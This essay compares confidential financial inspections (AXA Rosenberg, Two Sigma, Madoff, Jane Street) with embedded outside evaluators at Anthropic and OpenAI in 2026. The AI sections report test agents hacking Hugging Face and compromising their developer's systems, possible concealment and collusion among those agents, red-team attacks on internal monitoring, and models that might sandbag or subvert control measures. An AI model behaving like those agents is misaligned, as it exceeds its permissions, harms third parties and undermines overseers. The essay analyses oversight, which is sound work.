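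### Reconstructing the losses of August 2007

Outsiders cannot query a trading firm's model, but they can see market prices. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) used those prices to investigate the week in which many quantitative funds, including Renaissance's Medallion, suddenly lost money. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' code or trades, so they built a simple strategy of the same general type and calculated how it would have performed.

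The strategy bets that shares which did better than average yesterday will do worse today, and the reverse. For each of N shares, the size of the bet is:

w = −(r − m) / N

Here r is the share's return on the previous day and m is the average return of all the shares. If the average was 1%, the strategy bets against a share that rose 3% and buys an equal amount of one that fell 1%. Because the bets for and against balance, a rise or fall in the whole market should have little effect on the strategy's returns.

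The simulated strategy had been profitable for years but lost about 6.9% over the three days from 7 to 9 August. A fund that held $8 of positions for each dollar of its own money would have lost more than a quarter of its capital. On 10 August the strategy gained 5.9%. The rebound suggests that somebody had to sell a large portfolio quickly, which pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and that prices recovered when the selling stopped. Bad news about the companies would probably have lowered their prices for longer.

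Khandani and Lo presented this as a hypothesis. They thought the first seller was probably a fund with several strategies or a bank's trading desk, perhaps one whose lenders had demanded more collateral, but they could not name it. In a follow-up study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, they used records of individual transactions to date two waves of selling almost to the minute. The first ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and the second from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August.

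Even this did not identify the seller, because public transaction records don't include names. A simulation also could not show what any particular firm's model had done, or whether its managers had overruled it. Simons had ordered his staff to sell, but the public learned this only twelve years later, when Zuckerman described it. A regulator with the power to demand trading records could have asked at the time.

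## What regulators found when they inspected trading firms

Public trading records leave out names, but regulators can find out who placed each order. They have inspected trading firms for decades, so finance has a much longer record of confidential inspection than AI does. The public part of that record is skewed toward problems that were discovered, because those are what lead regulators to publish enforcement orders. An inspection that prevents harm leaves little public trace, as does one that misses a fraud nobody ever discovers. The cases below can show how inspections succeed or fail, but not how often.

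### What regulators can see

In the United States, brokers and exchanges report orders in listed shares and options to a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. A regulator can follow an order from the customer through each broker until it trades or the customer cancels it. The SEC required the exchanges to build the database after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Officials had needed months to work out why. Depositories, which hold shares centrally, can also show how many shares each broker holds on a given day.

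Hedge fund managers report to regulators on Form PF, which the SEC introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the rules in force in 2025, an adviser with at least $150 million in private funds had to file it at least once a year, and the largest hedge fund advisers had to file every quarter. The form covers their funds' borrowing, lenders and main types of investment. Since December 2023, the large advisers have also had to report certain emergencies within 72 hours, such as a fund losing 20% of its value within ten business days. Medallion lost about that much in August 2007.

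Form PF is confidential, while anyone can read the lists of holdings in Form 13F. The law specifically protects any trading strategies, research methods and software that the SEC obtains with Form PF, though the form does not ask for code or trading signals. Firms that trade only their own money do not file it. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved a longer version in February 2024, then postponed it three times during 2025.

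SEC examiners can visit a registered investment adviser, read its books and question its staff. How much they learn depends on what they ask for and whether they check the answers.

The European Union has more detailed rules for algorithmic trading. Article 17 of its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms to tell their national regulator that they trade this way. The regulator may then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, risk controls and tests. High-frequency traders must keep a time-stamped record of every order, including cancelled ones.

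A technical standard, RTS 6, adds the practical details. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a named person must approve it before it trades. For each important change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. It must be able to cancel all its orders at once in an emergency and must review its own systems every year. Orders also carry a code identifying the algorithm that made the decision, so a regulator can pick out one algorithm's trades without seeing how it works. But the firm does its own testing and writes its own annual review, so a regulator that asks no further questions is relying on the firm's account of itself.

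### The fight over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, proposed Regulation AT. It would have required firms that traded by algorithm on American futures exchanges to keep copies of their source code, with a history of changes, and show them to CFTC or Justice Department officials on request. The CFTC could already inspect ordinary business records on request, but to see code it had normally used a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court.

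In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because old code on one of its servers sent millions of unintended orders. To understand a similar accident in a futures market, regulators would need the version of the code that was running at the time, and the firm might no longer have it.

Trading firms accepted that they should preserve their code but objected to how easily the CFTC could obtain it. They said that code, unlike a business record of past trades, reveals what a firm will do next. Sergey Aleynikov's prosecution had shown how much a copy could be worth to a competitor. The firms also doubted that the CFTC could keep hackers out or stop officials from using what they had learned in later industry jobs.

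The fear of hackers was reasonable. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings, and the SEC later accused a group of traders of making more than $4.1 million from unpublished results stolen in the breach.

The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 to cover fewer firms. The commissioners would have had to approve each request by vote, and could have decided how staff would see the code, for instance at the firm's office. The CFTC still would not have needed a subpoena, so a firm could not have challenged a request in court before staff saw its code. The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who voted against it, became the agency's acting chairman two months later, and the proposal went no further.

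The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three general principles for exchanges that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, must check orders before they execute, and must tell the CFTC about serious disruptions. The principles do not require anyone to archive code. The CFTC can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm.

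The CFTC never put Regulation AT into effect, so nobody knows whether routine access to source code would have led to leaks or prevented accidents. Officials might have learned little from the code alone, since a trading program's behavior also depends on its data and settings.

### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California, used a computer model to choose shares for its clients. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimizer, weighed them against expected returns. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk model to the optimizer. Some risks arrived as percentages and others as decimals, but the code did not convert the decimals. The optimizer would treat a 5% risk as a hundredth of its real size if it arrived as 0.05.

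As a result, the optimizer largely ignored risks that many shares have in common, such as a downturn in one industry. The firm had run simulations before introducing the new model, but nobody independently checked the programmers' work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while testing a newer version and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told him and the others who knew to keep quiet and leave the error in place for the time being, according to the SEC's later case against Rosenberg (SEC, 2011). He could keep the error secret because only a small group of trusted researchers had full access to the code, and none of them was responsible for compliance.

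Meanwhile, clients were complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries. The error had caused this, but the firm blamed volatile markets. A London team testing the model because of these complaints had come close to finding the cause by August, and some of Rosenberg's researchers admitted the error to the team in early September. Later that month the firm's investment committee approved a correction, though some members did not know that the change was meant to fix an error. In October, when a director asked about the model's poor performance, Rosenberg told the board that he was not aware of significant mistakes.

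An employee finally told the chief executive about the error in late November 2009. The firm investigated over the winter and finished in mid-March 2010. That month the SEC announced that it was sending examiners, who arrived on 31 March. The firm told them about the error at the end of their first day and told its clients two weeks later.

The error had affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm repaid the money and paid a $25 million penalty. According to the SEC (2012), these cases were its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. The agency took no action against a former executive who had wanted to tell the chief executive about the error and later helped investigators understand the model.

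Secrecy delayed the disclosure. Clients learned about the error almost ten months after the firm's researchers did, and some kept losing money until the firm finished correcting the portfolios in November 2009. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that quantitative managers protecting trade secrets "often isolate their complex computer models from the firm's compliance" staff (quoted in ai-CIO's *AXA Rosenberg Settles With SEC, Paying $242 Million for Hiding Computer Glitch*).

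Secrecy does not explain why the mistake went unnoticed for the first 26 months, since the people with full access to the code did not notice it either. The SEC's examiners also did not find it. Their visit may have led the firm to tell its clients sooner, though the firm had already finished its own investigation and might have told them anyway.

### Two Sigma's unprotected models

Too many people at Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, could change how its models worked, whereas at AXA Rosenberg too few could see the code. Two Sigma's staff could alter some of the models' settings in a database without anyone's approval. According to the SEC's orders of January 2025, employees had recognized weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023.

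The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that, between November 2021 and August 2023, Two Sigma researcher Jian Wu took advantage of this by secretly changing at least fourteen models he had helped create. Two Sigma rewarded researchers for forecasts that its other models did not already make. Wu allegedly made his models copy the other models' forecasts, told the firm that his were original, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay.

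The changes caused Two Sigma to buy and sell amounts it had not intended. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Its employees had known about the weaknesses for more than two and a half years before Wu allegedly began to exploit them.

The SEC also objected that Two Sigma required departing employees to declare in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Someone who had already reported the weak controls to the SEC would have had to lie, refuse to sign or reveal that they were a whistleblower. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing whistleblowers in this way. The agreements put pressure on the people best placed to tell a regulator about those controls, though this does not prove that anyone kept silent as a result.

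Clients had little chance of discovering the problem. The trades were real, the statements were accurate, and a client who lost money would naturally have blamed the market. The SEC has staff who can analyse such models, and the Quantitative Analytics Unit in its examinations division helped with the case against Wu. Two Sigma's own employees had identified the weaknesses years earlier, but their managers did not act on that knowledge.

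### Madoff's imaginary trades

Bernard Madoff ran a respected share-dealing business and, separately, managed money for investors. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and use options to limit losses, but he invented the trades and used some investors' deposits to pay others' withdrawals. He said he followed a systematic strategy, though he was not a quantitative trader like Simons. He reported very steady profits and would not explain them, so the SEC's examiners had to judge a secret method that seemed to work.

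In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and his confession in December 2008. One, sent in 2005, gave about 30 reasons to think he was running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of his investment business but never checked his trades with an independent source.

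Despite Madoff's secrecy, the SEC had the legal power to inspect all of his firm's books throughout this period, as the securities-law blogger Hamilton (2009) pointed out. Its examiners used that power badly. In one examination, they drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for Madoff's trading data, but did not send it because they thought the reply would take too long to read. In another, Barclays responded to a request by reporting no recent transactions in Madoff's account. The official who received this answer did not follow it up or share it with the examiners on the case.

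Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of them. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then closer to fifteen. Examiners wanted to visit the funds that had placed money with him, but their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit.

The inspector general hired the consultancy FTI to find out what the missing checks would have revealed. FTI took the statements Madoff had sent one fund for 26 January 2005 and compared them with the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds most American shares. The statements showed 35,682,300 shares in fourteen companies, but Madoff's whole firm held only 90,200 shares in those companies at DTC. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment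 Securities* (2009), trading records also conflicted with client statements. On one day, another client's statements showed about twelve times as much trading in Oracle shares as Madoff's entire firm had reported.

After SEC investigators questioned Madoff in 2006, he expected them to make this check by calling DTC the following Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal. The SEC did not call, and the fraud continued for more than two years, until Madoff confessed.

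Some private investors correctly doubted that Madoff's strategy could produce such steady returns, or that he could find anyone to trade so many options with, and did not invest with him. But they had no legal power to obtain the trading records that would have proved them right, which only regulators and a few market bodies could access.

The failed inspections also made the fraud more convincing. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured people. Investors could not tell a thorough examination from a poor one, because both ended without a public accusation.

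### Jane Street in India

In April 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, for allegedly stealing a valuable trading strategy. Jane Street tried to keep the details secret, but a hearing that month revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. The parties settled in December 2024 without publishing the terms.

By then, press reports about the lawsuit had led the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, to examine Jane Street's trading. SEBI gave this reason in a 105-page order, which the National Stock Exchange of India reproduces in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI asked the exchange to look into the matter in July 2024, then spoke to Jane Street in August and received a written explanation of the trades.

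SEBI concentrated on the Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares, on days when options on it expired. The options' value depends on the index, but far more money is at stake in the options than in the shares. On 17 January 2024, SEBI's main example, options trading was 353 times as large as share trading, after adjusting for how strongly the options respond to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options. A trader with enough money to move the share prices could therefore lose a little on the shares and make much more on the options.

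SEBI accused Jane Street of doing this. It described the trading on 17 January in two stages.

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought about ₹43.7 billion of the bank shares and related futures, which supported the index. It also built up options positions that would profit if the index fell. These were equivalent to about ₹321 billion of shares, more than seven times as much as it had bought.
2. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down and made the options more valuable.

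SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made about ₹7.3 billion on the options. It also accused the firm of making large trades near the end of some expiry days to influence the index's closing level.

In February 2025 the exchange, acting on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to stop certain trading patterns. SEBI found that the firm was still running very large positions in May. On 3 July SEBI barred it from the Indian market and ordered it to deposit ₹48.4 billion, the alleged unlawful gains. The order covered Bank Nifty trading on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Kansal (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Jane Street made $4.3 billion from trading in India over about the same period. SEBI stressed that large profits are not evidence of wrongdoing. Jane Street deposited the money later in July, and SEBI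 lifted the ban.

Jane Street denies manipulation. It described the trades as arbitrage, saying it bought shares that were cheap compared with the options and sold the options. Traders often do this, and it helps keep prices consistent. But an arbitrageur normally holds roughly equal amounts on each side, so a rise or fall in the market makes little difference. SEBI considered the much larger options position a sign that Jane Street was betting on a fall.

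The exchange had examined the same trading and reported to SEBI in November 2024. In September 2026, Jane Street told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that neither the exchange's investigation nor SEBI's earlier one had found manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). It again denied manipulation in October (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*).

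So far the appeal has been about access to documents. Jane Street went to the tribunal in September 2025, complaining that SEBI was withholding material the firm needed for its defence. SEBI replied that Jane Street had enough and should explain its trading instead of asking for more, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). On 9 December 2026 the tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over missing trade and order records, according to Joshi's *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs with four Jane Street*. Business Today's *Jane Street gets partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional* (2026) reported that the ruling gave Jane Street only part of what it wanted. The tribunal has not decided whether the firm manipulated the market.

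Jane Street's secrecy probably did little to delay SEBI, because the exchange recorded the trades the day they took place. SEBI had no particular reason to study them until Jane Street went to court. Renaissance's lawsuit against its former researchers had also drawn attention to strategies it wanted to keep private, but Jane Street's lawsuit had much more expensive consequences.

### What trading records show and what they miss

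A trading firm can keep its methods secret, but each trade needs a counterparty, an exchange or broker to record it, and a depository to move the shares. Regulators can therefore judge much of the firm's conduct without examining its code or signals. Madoff could print any number on his clients' statements, but he had no control over DTC's records. SEBI could reconstruct Jane Street's trades minute by minute without knowing which model had generated them or why.

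AI developers leave much less evidence with outsiders than trading firms do. A customer can keep a copy of a model's answer, but the records of how the model was running stay with the developer. When its staff use an unreleased model, there may be no outside record of what they asked it to do. An inspector would have to rely on logs that the developer keeps and could alter, much as the SEC relied on Madoff's paperwork.

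Trading records are also poor evidence of a firm's purpose. Jane Street and SEBI agree that the firm bought shares in the morning and sold them later, but disagree about whether it meant to move the index. The size of the options position helps SEBI's case, but the firm's messages, instructions and code could provide more direct evidence. Without them, an inspector may be unable to tell aggressive trading from manipulation.

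Faults inside a model are even harder to find this way. An examiner with all of AXA Rosenberg's trades could have seen that the firm held large positions in certain industries, but an investment manager might do that deliberately. The mistake was in the code that converted the units. Two Sigma's trading records would have shown ordinary purchases and sales, with no sign that somebody had changed the models behind them. A list of software changes like the one RTS 6 requires might have revealed Wu's alterations, but only if the system had recorded them and somebody had compared them with the approvals.

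Regulators also tend to examine one firm at a time, but some dangers arise from many firms doing the same thing. Even a thorough inspection of Medallion alone would not have revealed the overlap with its rivals that was so costly in August 2007. Officials now get some information about borrowing and concentration across hedge funds from Form PF, but it would be less useful in a panic that developed over three days, since even the largest advisers file full reports only once a quarter.

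## What happened when outside evaluators entered AI companies

SEC examiners can require an investment adviser to show them its records, but no American regulator has a similar routine power over AI developers. Outside evaluators therefore need an AI company's permission to enter, and they work on terms the company has accepted.

Outside evaluators mostly used to test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do harm inside the company during development, and that safety also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs. In 2026 developers began to allow embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work on the developer's premises and in its systems.

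### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, covers the terms of the investigation as well as its findings.

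The two sides agreed that the investigators would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was reasonable, but it led the investigators to put part of the blame on the test, because an estimated 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended.

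OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said that related misbehaviour had begun in training in May and that agents kept compromising its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also had to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

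The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they twice reported gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI added transcripts from a simpler, broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on OpenAI's initial selection.

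The investigators checked the larger set of transcripts by taking 100 random messages from a separate record and looking in the set for the agents that had sent them. The set covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check was useful, but OpenAI had supplied both sets of records. The SEC could have compared Madoff's statements with the records of an independent depository, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had little outside evidence beyond Hugging Face's account of the attack.

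The outside evaluators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not send questions to the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose includes that kind of black-box access.

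METR took no payment, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the evidence and gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. The investigators needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and nobody could have read them all in time. They relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR reports that this model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

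### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also gave comments, and the investigators changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' written reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI was more likely worried that the excerpts would give clues about how it trains models to reason than that rivals would train their own models on them. Developers often hide reasoning to prevent such training, known as distillation, but a hundred short excerpts are far too few for it.

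OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The last of these matters most to outsiders, because the model's training might help explain its behaviour, although the agreed questions did not cover training.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also praises OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly during a busy period and calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". But where the report paraphrases a passage instead of quoting it, other researchers can't check the interpretation against the original wording and have to trust the investigators.

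### Whether guests can be independent

Critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent on such terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that it is not. The essay is about Anthropic's plan to invite METR in, but most of its argument also applies to OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that a company can end its access at any time.

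METR's own report provides some support for this view. In a footnote, METR says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers cannot tell which judgments these concerns affected.

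METR's record suggests that it can criticise companies while depending on them for access. In May, METR (2026) said that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring systems, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, the second with a colleague from Redwood. Staff found new weaknesses both times. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it assesses.

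But money cannot buy access, and this is the best-supported claim in Gyges. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. However, an AI developer can remove its evaluators, as a bank cannot do with its supervisors, unless Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act.

The limits on scope seem more damaging than the redactions. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed important facts from its answers, but this gave no assurance about the questions METR had agreed not to ask. The public learned a great deal about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

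### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei promised in September that evaluators would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been privately negotiating for significant control over publication.

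The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who had experience of earlier evaluations, told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

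Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish. However, it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

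These replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic's terms for new firms fell short of what Amodei had promised, because even a temporary right to approve a report is editorial control. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with its promise, because a company that can only delete facts cannot rewrite a conclusion, although it can make the conclusion hard to believe by deleting the evidence.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

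Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work going to Faculty, Accenture's AI business. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic would pay for the work. Anthropic acknowledged that money from a shared fund or the government would be better, and no standards for this kind of evaluation existed yet.

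The conflict of interest remains despite Anthropic's candour. Accenture is large enough to withstand losing one client, unlike a small evaluator. But it also sells many other services, so if Anthropic became a big customer or partner, Accenture could face the same temptation as Enron's auditor. Accenture was also the kind of newcomer whose reports Anthropic said it would approve, though Anthropic did not name specific firms.

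METR has different terms. On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact sensitive information.

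Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help criminals and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this material and give the public "reasoned conclusions" about it. This is the usual argument for confidential inspection, and METR's first results under the new arrangement soon showed how well such inspection worked.

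### A verdict without most of the evidence

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters to people outside the company because, if AI can do most of the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for safety measures to keep up. Rivals would also like to know how Anthropic sped up its research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

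The published part still gave outsiders new information. In its August risk report, Anthropic had described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Working from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate but leave quite different impressions, and without an outside evaluator the public would have had only Anthropic's.

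METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, so its right to redact did not stop METR from reporting an unfavorable finding.

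The redactions prevented anyone else from checking the verdict. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Other researchers' opinions would be most useful in this situation, because the judgment was difficult and two careful teams could have reached different answers from the same evidence. By contrast, if a financial auditor reports that a company's cash matches its bank statements, another auditor would confirm it.

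The same right of redaction therefore kept more from the public at Anthropic than at OpenAI. An account of what some agents did in July contains few commercial secrets, so OpenAI could remove them without weakening the conclusions much. An assessment of how fast a company's research is advancing consists largely of commercial secrets, so redaction can hide most of the evidence.

Even so, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

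### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work more than independent assessment. He welcomes the pilot as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

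Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published their terms in some detail. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will examine whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

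The table compares four of the arrangements. In each, the evaluator may say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people for six days | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Any non-public information |
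| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results about models used only inside the company |

The last restriction on Transluce keeps a whole subject from public view, because outsiders have no other way to test an internal model. The group will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a sensible protection because a company faces no consequences for refusing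 in private.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not redact one of Apollo's findings just because it is unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding will often rest on confidential evidence, and then the rule depends on OpenAI's good faith. Apollo can at least tell readers that something is missing.

The limits on conversation may matter more than the redactions. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

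Two cases at trading firms support her point. Employees at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma knew about the faults in their firms' models long before any regulator did. An OpenAI employee with a similar worry could not raise it privately with Apollo, because the company would hear about the conversation first. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

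### Evaluators who work for several companies

In the spring, METR had assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. An evaluator that sees inside several companies can compare them and notice a shared problem, like the overlapping portfolios that hurt trading firms in August 2007, but it also holds the secrets of several competitors.

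METR (2026) explained in February how it handles confidential information, which it sorts into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a code name. According to METR, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later probed its computer systems in 2026, but it believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

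A strict ban on evaluating two companies at once would have reduced this risk but left each company with fewer evaluators, when qualified people are already scarce. By the end of November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company had ruled out an organisation that worked for the other. They could still require different people to evaluate each company. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which resemble the garden leave that trading firms impose on departing staff.

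### The White House framework

Governments can be secretive about inspection too. A June executive order directed American officials to set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced AI models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House had finished the framework for these reviews but did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, leaving others in the industry, researchers and allied governments to guess what it contained.

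The framework should settle which models the government will review and how officials will handle them. Under the order, the government may get access up to 30 days before release, and the rules are supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks. "Trusted partners" will also get early access, but Axios could not find out who they are or whether they include foreign governments.

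The White House declined to tell Axios the reason for its decision. The best argument for it is that secrecy protects the tests. The order classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to appear less capable than it was, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack American officials can recognise. Companies may also be more willing to join a voluntary scheme if they can discuss its terms in private.

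This argument justifies hiding the test questions but not the whole framework. Publishing the rules on which models qualify for review, or how long officials may keep a copy, would not help anyone cheat. A small developer needs to know which models qualify to tell whether its next one might be covered. Financial regulation routinely makes this distinction. A hedge fund's answers on Form PF are confidential, but the blank form and its instructions are public.

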